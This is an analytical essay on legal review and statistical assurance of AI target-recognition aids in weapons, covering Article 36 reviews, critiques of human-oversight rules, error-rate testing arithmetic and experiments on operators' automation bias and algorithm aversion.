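Those who favour a narrow reading start from the idea that a weapon causes harm. A Pentagon working definition, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduced in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, limits weapon systems to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. The 2009 *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare*, which a group of experts wrote at Harvard, defines means of warfare as weapons, weapon systems or platforms used for attack. A list of suggested targets does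 not itself injure anyone. Nobody expects a legal review of each new map, even though maps, like binoculars and radios, also influence who gets attacked.

Even under the narrow reading, the law still governs the use of decision aids. Article 57 of the same protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. A commander who follows a bad recommendation without checking it may break that rule, whether or not the software was reviewed.

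However, the treaty's wording is broader than "weapon". In the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, "methods and means" covers weapons in the widest sense and the way forces use them. Australia's definition, in the same ICRC guide, expressly includes targeting devices. Klonowska, in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare*, argued that reviews should extend to AI decision aids, because software that causes no damage itself can still affect whether attacks comply with the law.

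A practical argument also supports reviewing the recognition program itself. Suppose a program regularly labels farm trucks as rocket launchers, and an air force bombs the trucks with an ordinary guided bomb. A review of the bomb would find nothing wrong. Unless lawyers also review the program, nobody has to check before it is fielded whether using it with the bomb will lead to unlawful attacks. Article 57 applies only once someone is planning an attack, and by then the person who must verify the target may have no way of knowing how often the program is wrong.

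The broad reading seems better for software whose purpose is to nominate targets. The comparison with maps shows that this reading needs a limit, but unlike this software, a map does not label a particular truck hostile. Lawyers could limit the reading to tools that armed forces design or adopt to propose specific targets for attack, and exclude general intelligence and planning software. That limit would still be hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, which might both summarise weather reports and rank targets.

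Even under the broad reading, Article 36 might not add much to the assurance burden. Each state conducts its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them, and the treaty sets no standard for accuracy. A careful reviewer would want to know the tool's error rates in the places where forces plan to use it and how operators respond to its advice, but a less careful one might approve the tool just because a human makes the final decision.

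### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that relying on a human decision in this way can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions that a machine made alone, while others told officials to use their discretion or required their involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that the evidence did not show people could provide the oversight these policies expected. He also argued that the policies gave governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because an official was there to correct them, and that this official could take the blame when something went wrong.

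Green was writing about algorithms in civilian government, in settings such as courts and welfare offices, but the objection applies fairly easily to weapons. A rule that restricts only fully automated decisions gives an agency an incentive to add a person, even one who approves everything. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 creates a similar incentive. A developer whose recogniser is too unreliable to pass a senior review as an autonomous weapon can avoid the review by adding an approval button, although the button makes the weapon safer only if the operator uses it well.

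One reply to Green's objection is that the Pentagon's rules require more than a person pressing a button. Semi-autonomous weapons need realistic testing, interfaces that trained operators can understand, and operators who know the system's limits. If the armed services did all this thoroughly, and tested the operator and software together, an unreliable recogniser with a passive operator should fail the tests. On this view, the objection applies more to militaries that ignore their own rules than to the rules themselves.

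That reply is only partly convincing, because of who does the checking. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the three senior officials must verify that its interface, training and procedures have been shown to let operators exercise appropriate judgment. A semi-autonomous weapon relies on its operators' judgment for every target, but the directive doesn't require the senior officials to check anything. The armed service that wants the weapon certifies its own operators' training. The operational test office provides some outside scrutiny, but it approves test plans only for major programmes and others it has chosen to oversee.

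Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review that case. Public review would be difficult for a classified weapon, but requiring evidence would not be difficult. The Pentagon could require an independent check of how operators perform when given false cues for semi-autonomous weapons too, without sending every new gunsight through the full senior review.

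## How far can a human check relax the requirement on the machine?

If testers measured how often operators approve false cues, they could work out how much less they need to prove about the software. Let f be the chance that the software marks a non-target as a target, which is a false cue, and let h be the share of false cues that the operator approves. The system attacks a non-target only when both errors occur, so it attacks a fraction f × h of the non-targets it examines. If the software marks one farm truck in 100 as a target, and the operator approves one in ten of those cues, the system attacks one farm truck in 1,000.

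Suppose an army accepts at most one wrong engagement per 1,000 non-targets. Without an operator, f, the fraction of non-targets that the software marks as targets, has to be 0.001 or less. An error-free run of 1,000 trials isn't enough to show this, because software that marks one non-target in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without an error. Its chance of completing 3,000 is only about 5%, so an error-free run of that length gives 95% confidence that f is no higher than 0.001. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n trials with no errors is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), as some surgeons were claiming that nobody had died in their series of operations.

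With an operator, f can be as high as 0.001 divided by h, so the number of error-free trials falls to 3,000 × h:

| Wrong-approval rate (h) | Highest acceptable f | Error-free software trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 0.92 | 0.0011 | 2,760 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 300 |

An operator's check reduces the number of trials needed in proportion to the false cues the operator catches, so catching 90% of them reduces the trials by 90%, and catching 8% reduces them by only 8%.

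*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states the rule for independent trials, a condition testers can easily break. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 3,000 pictures of a parked truck in 100 seconds, but the pictures are almost identical and amount to little more than one trial. Independent trials need different vehicles in different places and weather. They are expensive, so a programme has a strong reason to want 300 instead of 3,000.

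### Testing the operator

The table treats h as known, but testers have to demonstrate it, which they can only do with false cues. By the rule of three, showing that h is at most 0.1 takes about 30 false cues with no wrong approvals. Many good operators would fail this test. Someone who approves 5% of false cues has only about a 21% chance of getting through 30 without a mistake. Testers can allow for mistakes by using more cues, for example 76 if they permit three wrong approvals. They also need to test more than one operator, since a careful gunner's result doesn't show how a tired or careless one would do.

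Collecting the false cues can use up the whole saving. If f is 0.01, the software produces one false cue for every 100 non-targets, so it has to examine 3,000 non-targets to produce 30, as many as a test of the software alone would have needed. The total is the same for any f and h that just meet the limit, because testers need 3/h false cues and each one takes 1/f non-targets, which comes to 3/(f × h), or 3,000.

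The operator's check therefore reduces the amount of testing only if testers can get false cues with less effort. The obvious way is to plant them by drawing boxes around non-targets that the software did not mark. A tester could plant 30 in an afternoon. But operators may find planted cues easier to reject than the software's own false cues, which tend to mark things that look like targets.

Testers who have both limits can multiply them, so 0.01 for the software and 0.1 for the operator give 0.001. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. A system exactly at the army's limit would have at most about one chance in 400 of passing both error-free tests, while 95% confidence allows up to one in 20. In principle, testers could halve both tests, to 150 software trials and 15 false cues, and keep their 95% confidence. However,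 this extra caution only protects against luck in the sampling, and doesn't help if the software and the operator make their mistakes on the same scenes.

### Real targets that the operator refuses

An operator can reduce h to zero by refusing every cue, so a requirement on h is useless without one on how many real targets the operator approves. How well an operator can keep h low while still approving real targets depends on their sensitivity, d′. This is the distance between the average target and the average non-target as the operator perceives them, measured in standard deviations within each group. At a d′ of zero, the operator cannot tell targets from non-targets.

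If real targets and false cues follow bell curves of equal width, an operator with a d′ of 1 who approves only 10% of false cues will also refuse about 61% of real targets. An operator with a d′ of 2.3 who is equally strict will refuse about 15%. An army would probably not accept losing most of its targets, so it would press the less sensitive operator to approve more cues, and h would rise.

The Air Force advisers' two settings for radar recognisers show how good an operator must be to improve on stricter software. The looser setting found 90% of targets and marked 50% of non-targets, while the stricter one found 50% of targets and marked 10% of non-targets. An operator who approved 20% of the looser setting's false cues would bring its rate of wrong engagements down to that of the stricter one. If that operator also refused more than 44% of the real targets it marked, the stricter software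 alone would do better. To break even, the operator needs a d′, a measure of the ability to tell targets from non-targets, of about 1.

### When targets are rare

Even when f is low, most cues can be false. Suppose the software examines 1,000 vehicles on a road network, and ten of them are missile launchers. It marks 90% of launchers and 5% of everything else. That gives nine correct cues and about 50 false ones, so about 85% of the cues are wrong. If 200 of the vehicles were launchers, the same software would produce 180 correct cues and 40 false ones, and only 18% would be wrong.

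If p is the share of objects that are targets, D is the probability of detecting a target, and f is the probability of falsely cueing a non-target, the chance that a cue is right is p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × f). When p is small, most cues are false unless f is smaller still.

An operator might then review the cues, approving 90% of the correct ones and rejecting 90% of the false ones. On the road with ten launchers, the system would then attack about eight launchers and five other vehicles, so more than a third of the attacks would still be wrong.

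This also makes the army's limit look less strict. At one wrong engagement per 1,000 non-targets, the system on that road would attack one wrong vehicle for every eight launchers. With only one launcher among the 1,000 vehicles, wrong attacks would slightly outnumber right ones. A commander probably cares more about the share of attacks that are wrong than about the share of farm trucks that survive. A limit on f × h controls the share of wrong attacks only if somebody knows how common the targets are.

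Test ranges tend to hide the problem, because testers need plenty of targets to measure detection. If half the vehicles on a range are launchers, only about 5% of this software's cues are false. Operators who train there will learn that the cues are nearly always right, and may keep trusting them in a place where most are wrong.

### When the same scenes fool both

The calculations so far have used fixed values of f and h. In practice both vary from scene to scene, and they may well vary together. Both the software and the operator should usually identify a farm truck correctly in the open at noon, but at dusk, with a tarpaulin over its load, both may mistake it for a launcher.

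Suppose 90% of scenes are easy, with an f of 0.001 and an h of 0.02. In the other 10%, f is 0.091 and h is 0.6. The average f is then 0.01 and the average h is 0.078. Their product, 0.00078, is inside the army's limit.

The real rate is about 0.0055, or one wrong engagement per 180 non-targets, which is seven times what the averages predict. Easy scenes contribute 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.000018, and hard scenes contribute 0.1 × 0.091 × 0.6 = 0.00546. In general, the mean of f × h equals the mean of f times the mean of h, plus the covariance of f and h. The covariance is positive when scenes with a high f also tend to have a high h, and here it accounts for 0.0047 of the 0.0055.

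Testers here would underestimate h if they planted false cues evenly across ordinary scenes, because about 91% of the software's false cues come from hard scenes. They would measure an h of 0.078. If they instead collected the software's own false cues, they would measure about 0.55, and multiplying that by the average f of 0.01 gives the correct rate. These cues take thousands of trials to collect, but they are much more informative than planted ones.

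Even the correct rate applies only where the mix of scenes is the same. If 30% of scenes were hard, because of fog or because the enemy had learned to hide vehicles among farm equipment, the rate would triple to about 0.016 with the same software and operator.

### What mammography adds

This way of modelling a person and a machine comes from breast cancer screening. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) studied a tool that marks features on an X-ray for a specialist, called a reader, to examine. The reader then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The paper treated the reader and the tool as two parts of a redundant system, and adapted a method engineers had used to study components that fail together.

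Strigini and colleagues concentrated on missed cancers rather than false marks, but the structure is much the same. In their first model, the reader and the tool search separately, and detection fails only if both miss the cancer. The probability of this is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance. They then set this model aside as too restrictive, because readers might search and judge differently when they could see the tool's marks.

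The second model accounts for the tool's influence on the reader. For each class of X-ray, it uses the chance that the reader fails when the tool is right and the chance that the reader fails when the tool is wrong. In an example with invented but realistic numbers, readers missed 14% of the cancers that the tool had marked and 18% of those it hadn't on easy cases. On difficult cases, they missed 40% of the marked cancers and 90% of the unmarked ones. If 90% of cases are easy, the system as a whole misses 18.9% of cancers.

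Making the tool ten times less likely to fail on easy cases reduced that figure only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases reduced it to 17.1%, even though only a tenth of the cases were difficult. Readers hardly needed the tool on easy cases, so improving it there did little. The difference is larger in the targeting example. Dividing f by ten in the easy scenes leaves the rate of wrong engagements at about 0.0055, while dividing it by ten in the hard scenes lowers the rate to about 0.00056, which meets the limit.

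Covariance can also be negative, if the machine does best on the cases the person finds hardest. Strigini and colleagues point out that a tool especially good at finding the cancers readers tend to miss could be very useful even if it did worse on most others. This is another reason to give a target-recognition operator different evidence from the software's, such as a daylight camera for checking thermal cues.

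Strigini and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt, which weakens the models. Readers may become less attentive as a tool improves. They may also behave differently in a clinic, where fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer, than in a trial where the proportion is much higher. Engineers who reduce f may therefore increase h by giving operators less reason to look. Multiplying the old h by the new f is reasonable after a small change to the software but risky after a large one.

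Comparing average results with and without the machine may not reveal such effects either. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, warned that common assessment methods can miss cases in which a computer aid makes decisions worse. They developed another method and used it to reanalyse a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both with and without computer support.

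### How much of the decision is the operator's?

Another line of work measures how much influence the operator has. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, defined the human share of responsibility as the fraction of the uncertainty about an attack that remains once the machine's classification is known. The formula is H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Z is whether the system attacks an object, Y is whether the machine classified it as a target, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a yes-or-no outcome that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1.

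Suppose the machine marks half of all objects, and the operator attacks 90% of the marked ones and 10% of the others. The operator then attacks half of all objects, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If we know whether the machine marked an object, we can predict the operator's choice with 90% accuracy, so the remaining entropy is about 0.47 bits. The human share is therefore about 47%. It would be zero if the operator always followed the machine, and 100% if the operator's choices were independent of the machine's marks.

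Douer and Meyer predicted the share for a weapon by assuming a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is and values each outcome as the machine's designers do. They also assumed that the operator and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of the object, that neither changes over time, and that time pressure is not a factor. They describe perfect rationality and knowledge as a best case. Assuming uncorrelated properties also seems generous for aided recognition, where the operator often judges a cue using an image from the same sensor.

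The human share depends mostly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity (d′) to the operator's. It falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero above three times. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is about 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, since the operator has little reason to defer to a poor machine. The share also rises if the two weigh errors so differently that their thresholds for calling something a target are far apart. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, this raises the share from under 10% to 40–50%.

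In this model, the human share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. This is because the model leaves out time, and the two arrangements differ mainly when an operator is distracted or too slow.

Douer and Meyer concluded that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading, because a person can make the final decision and still contribute very little. Their argument about influence is convincing, but an operator with little influence isn't necessarily a poor safeguard.

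### Influence and protection

Suppose the machine marks 1,000 of 2,000 objects, and ten of the marks are false. The operator refuses exactly those ten, approves the other 990, and attacks nothing else. The human share is only about 4%, because the operator nearly always agrees with the machine, yet h is zero and the operator has prevented every wrong engagement. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin for each object has a human share of 100%, but half of the false marks end in an attack.

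An assurance case needs a value for h, which the measure cannot provide. A low share still warrants a closer look, because an operator who approves everything also has a low share. Only a test with false cues can distinguish that operator from the one who refused the ten false marks.

The value of a check also depends on what an error costs. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory, where a sensor alerts an operator when a milk container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and obeying a false one ruins an average of 5,040 shekels' worth of milk and detergent. Climbing up to look inside an empty container delays production and costs 750 shekels.

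Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. But the sensor is so reliable that when it indicates a container is empty and the operator believes it is full, there is still a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Flushing it then has an expected loss of about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for checking. The best policy is always to follow the sensor, so the human share is zero.

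The right choice depends on the costs as well as the probabilities. If flushing a full container cost more than about 330,000 shekels, the operator would be right to check whenever they had a doubt. Wrongly attacking a bus is much worse than ruining a tank of milk, so an operator's doubt may justify a check even when the software is far more accurate than the operator. Checking helps only if the operator has time to look again and can see something that resolves the doubt.

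### What people did in the laboratory

Rational operators would defer to a much better machine, but real operators defer too little, at least in a simple task. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors. They judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green square showed an aid's verdict. The heights of good and defective items overlapped, and the experimenters controlled each student's d′ by changing the overlap. Each student did 100 trials with a weak aid and 100 with a strong one.

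| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Predicted human share | Measured human share | d′ of student and aid together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

Weak students using the strong aid had almost four times as much influence on the joint decision as was optimal under the model, and this made the result worse. Together, the students and the aid reached a d′ of 2.0, while the aid alone reached 2.3. Students who were as good as the strong aid raised d′ to 2.6, though the best possible combination would have reached 3.0.

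The second experiment is closer to how armed forces use aided recognition. Thirty students, all with a d′ of 1, used two aids with a d′ of 2.3. One aid had a sensible threshold for the task, while the other had a very low threshold, as in the engineering case for the aided role, and flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones. The students' share rose to 85% with the low-threshold aid, compared with 43% with the other. Their combined d′ was only 1.0 with the low-threshold aid, which the students could have managed alone, and 2.0 with the other.

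So the students had the most influence in the arrangement where they performed worst. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since even a perfectly rational student could have reached only 1.4 with the low-threshold aid. These undergraduates judged rectangles, 40% of the items were defective, and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Trained gunners might do better, although they rarely get such prompt feedback and their targets may be much rarer.

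In Douer and Meyer (2022), *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, one student in each pair did a similar task while the other watched. The watchers gave too little weight to the aid's abilities when they judged how much their partner had contributed. This error could distort blame after an accident.

The entropy measure doesn't work for a single past decision, because one event has no distribution of outcomes. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, instead proposed one measure of the person's share of the information behind the decision and another of how reasonable the decision was. In their example, one object in five is a signal, meaning an object the machine is meant to detect. The machine has a d′ of 2 and the person has a d′ of 1.5. The machine flags an object. The flag alone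 implies a 72% chance that the object is a signal, but what the person sees alone implies only a 1% chance. Combining the two properly gives 8%.

The person rejects the flag, but the object is a signal. By the first measure, the person supplied 79% of the information, despite being less sensitive than the machine. By the second, the rejection was entirely reasonable, even though a missed signal was counted as twice as bad as a false acceptance. A test that scored operators on this outcome alone would mark the rejection as a failure, and might lead them to approve the next flag they doubted.

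## Do operators catch wrong cues?

Operators catch most of a machine's wrong identifications in some experiments and hardly any in others. They do best when they can see the object clearly, know what to look for, and have reached their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer. They do worst when they see the machine's cue first and can't easily check it.

Experimenters look for two kinds of mistake, and the same person can make both. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows the advice is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Only automation bias raises h, the share of false cues that the operator approves, but a strongly averse operator would reject many real targets.

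### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and done the same task in an earlier survey.

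The main analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the visible features were enough to determine the answer. Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), while civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

Neither percentage is a wrong-approval rate. The totals seem to cover every easy round with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues' regression on only the trials with wrong advice predicted that cadets would switch to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

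Even 8.3% is too low to use as h. It doesn't count cadets who had already made the same mistake as the machine, because they had no answer to change. In a targeting system, an operator in that position would approve the cue and the system would attack the wrong vehicle. The cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. If they did equally well in the timed rounds, and kept their answer whenever the machine agreed with it, they would have ended up wrong in about 31% of the trials with wrong advice: 23% in which they started out wrong, plus the 8.3% in which the machine misled them. The civilians got only 52% right in practice, little better than guessing, and probably ended up wrong in half to two-thirds of such trials. These estimates are rough because the time limit may have made people less accurate in the timed rounds than in practice, while learning from practice may have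 made them more accurate.

The amount of testing the software needs depends heavily on which percentage is used for h. Under the limit of one wrong engagement per 1,000 non-targets, a developer would plan for 117 error-free trials if h is 3.9%, 249 if it is 8.3%, and 930 if it is 31%.

Kahn and colleagues also reported that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and described this as algorithm aversion. These percentages have the same denominators, and they seem to count people who already agreed with the correct advice and so did not switch. They therefore do not show that cadets rejected nearly half of all the correct advice they received. Based on the practice scores, cadets probably ignored about half of the advice that would have corrected a mistake.

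The cadets were clearly harder to mislead than the civilians, but it is less certain why. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. The difference remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, none of which predicted who would follow wrong advice.

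The earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Among those advised by an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but do not yet recognise its limits.

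That may be right, but the measure is how often people switched, whether or not the advice was correct. Someone who switches less often might be better at spotting bad advice or might just be stubborn. The respondents got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, so many of them had good reason to take advice, whatever its source.

### When the machine points first

*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports a very different result. Students at Colorado State University wore an augmented-reality headset, which draws graphics over the wearer's view of the world. They studied a picture of a small object made of toy bricks for five seconds, then looked for it among 48 similar objects around a room. They searched either without help or with the headset showing an arrow pointing to the object, a small map marking its position,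 or a picture of it that stayed in view.

For 28 of the students, the cues were wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials, a similar object with a different colour and shape replaced the real target in the room. The experimenters had warned these students that the cues might be unreliable and had told them how to report that the target was absent.

The students chose the right object 89% of the time when the arrow was correct but 13% of the time when it was wrong, an error rate of 87%. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% to 43% when the cue was wrong. Each student saw only two wrong cues of each type, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between the arrow and the picture was large and statistically significant. Warden and colleagues elsewhere put the error rate for the two cues that marked a location at about 92%, and attribute most of these errors to automation bias.

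These students did much worse than the cadets, probably in part because they saw the arrow before they had looked at anything and could follow it without forming a view of their own. The cadets had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so following wrong advice meant overruling their own judgment. An operator using aided target recognition is usually in the students' position, because the purpose of a cue is to save the operator from searching.

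The cadets could also check the advice more easily. They had a guide to the three features that mattered, while a student following an arrow had to compare an object with a memory of a picture. When the picture stayed in view, the same students made far fewer errors. Part of that improvement may have come from having to examine many objects, since the picture gave no location. Students also took longer with the picture than with no help, while the arrow saved them about 10 seconds.

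Time pressure does not explain the gap. The cadets had at most 10 seconds in the easier rounds, while the students searched until they chose an object. The students who knew that cues could be wrong took no longer overall than a second group whose cues were always right. The first group slowed down when a cue was wrong, so some may have noticed a problem, but they usually selected the cued object anyway.

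The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in one respect. A student who doubted the arrow had to check the other objects in the room to be sure that the target was absent, whereas a gunner who doubts a cue can refuse it without first finding the real target. But the experiment may understate the danger in another respect, because the students were not under fire and had good reason to treat the task as a puzzle and take their time.

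### Advice that nobody can check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants no way to check a robot's opinion against the image it concerned. They told participants that they were flying an armed drone and that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight greyscale images of places for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its own opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

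The robot's opinions were random. It disagreed with the participant half the time, and participants were not told during the task whether they or the robot had been right. The first experiment had 135 participants, who met either a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of it. The second was online and had 423 participants.

When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy was 72% and 65% before they received the robot's identification. In the cases where it disagreed, their final accuracy was 54% and 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed their identification in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box, and in 68% of disagreements with the humanoid.

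The reversal rates of 58% and 67% include cases in which the robot was right. Participants whose first answer was correct were somewhat less likely to change it, so wrong advice changed right answers at slightly lower rates. When the robot's answer matched theirs, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time, including when both were wrong. Counting these shared mistakes, participants accepted at most about 70% of the robot's wrong identifications in the first experiment and 78% in the second.

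Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The participants would have done better to ignore the robot, but it is less clear that they were unreasonable. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55%, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who didn't. The online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were. If someone was right 72% of the time, a perfectly accurate robot would have disagreed with them in about three of the 12 trials. This robot disagreed in six, but that difference is hard to notice when nobody reveals the correct answers.

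Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not resemble any real targeting procedure, but it shows what can happen when an operator has only a weak impression of their own to compare with the machine's classification. A gunner looking at a few warm pixels through fog might be in a similar position. Participants were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they may have been more careful to avoid killing a civilian by mistake.

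Soldiers face a similar problem with combat identification aids, which are meant to prevent friendly fire. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) describes two designs that let a soldier send a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target. A returned signal identifies the target as a friend. If no signal returns, the target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose equipment has failed. A soldier who treats a missing signal as proof of an enemy makes the same error as a gunner who approves a false cue.

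*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports an experiment in which 12 American military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an automatic combat identification aid. The aid was 100% reliable in some conditions and 60% reliable in others, and the soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. How well they could see significantly affected their decisions about whom to engage. Few other experiments have used live fire, but 12 people are too few to estimate how often soldiers in general would approve a wrong cue.

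### Personnel who distrust the machine

Studies of military personnel have tended to find less deference than the student experiments did. The largest, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a rebuilt interface of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

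Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, gives more detail in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

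This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to software. It is much weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because the study compared two sources of a recommendation. An officer who approved 60% of wrong targets from a human analyst and 50% of wrong targets from an AI would show algorithm aversion and still have an h of 0.5.

The result about detailed information is also ambiguous. The details may have helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, which should lower h, or they may only have made the AI seem more credible, in which case people would approve more of its wrong targets as well as more of its right ones. According to the abstract, the explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation, but testing that would require recommendations known to be wrong.

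Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues did use wrong labels in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In 2024 they showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a person carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone towards friendly soldiers. The cadets controlled a remote gun with a mouse and had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films had boxes and labels like those of real recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

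The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. The researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. With 81 participants, a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

However, an operator who ignores wrong labels can still shoot the wrong person. Even in the sharper films of one set, cadets decided correctly only about 29% of the time when the person had a camera, shooting most of the people who carried one, compared with about 93% when the person had a rifle. These figures assume that the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model. In the other set, cadets wrongly shot someone holding a phone only about 6% of the time in the sharper films and 13% in the less sharp ones.

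So the cadets' independence from the software did not make them a reliable check on it. If a recogniser had labelled the camera a rifle, they would have fired about 70% of the time, based on their own judgement. Correct labels did not stop them from firing at people with cameras either, which is a drawback of ignoring software that is usually right.

Some distrust of machines concerns moral judgment more than identification. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on military ethical dilemmas from a robot or a human. Several of those advised by the robot doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But someone who would never rely on software to judge whether an attack is justified may still trust it to identify a vehicle as a launcher, and the decision to attack may then look easy.

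### Why better software can get less scrutiny

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Even a perfectly attentive operator should approve a larger share of false cues when cues are usually right, so the extra errors may not be due to laziness.

If 99% of cues are correct and one looks slightly odd, the operator is more likely to be wrong than the software. If only half are correct, the same oddity is a good reason to reject the cue. An ideal operator multiplies the odds that a cue is correct by the strength of the evidence they see, and approves if the result is high enough to justify the risk of a wrong attack.

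This can be put into a formula. Let q be the share of cues that are right, and let k be how many times worse a wrong attack is than refusing a real target. With the bell curves used earlier for real targets and false cues, the ideal operator's wrong-approval rate is

h = Φ( ln[q / ((1 − q) × k)] / d′ − d′/2 )

where d′ is the operator's sensitivity and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For an operator with a d′ of 1.5, it gives these values:

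| Share of cues that are right | h if both errors are equally bad | Wrong approvals per 1,000 cues | h if a wrong attack is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 113 | 1% |
| 80% | 57% | 114 | 9% |
| 95% | 89% | 44 | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 10 | 78% |

When both errors are equally bad, improving the software from 50% to 80% correct does not reduce the number of wrong approvals. There are fewer false cues, but the operator approves a larger share of them. The operator does refuse fewer real targets, about 5% instead of 23%. Going from 80% to 95% cuts false cues to a quarter, but wrong approvals only to about two-fifths.

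An operator who treats a wrong attack as ten times worse has a much lower h but refuses more targets. When 80% of cues are correct, this operator would refuse about 44% of real targets. But h still rises quickly as the software improves.

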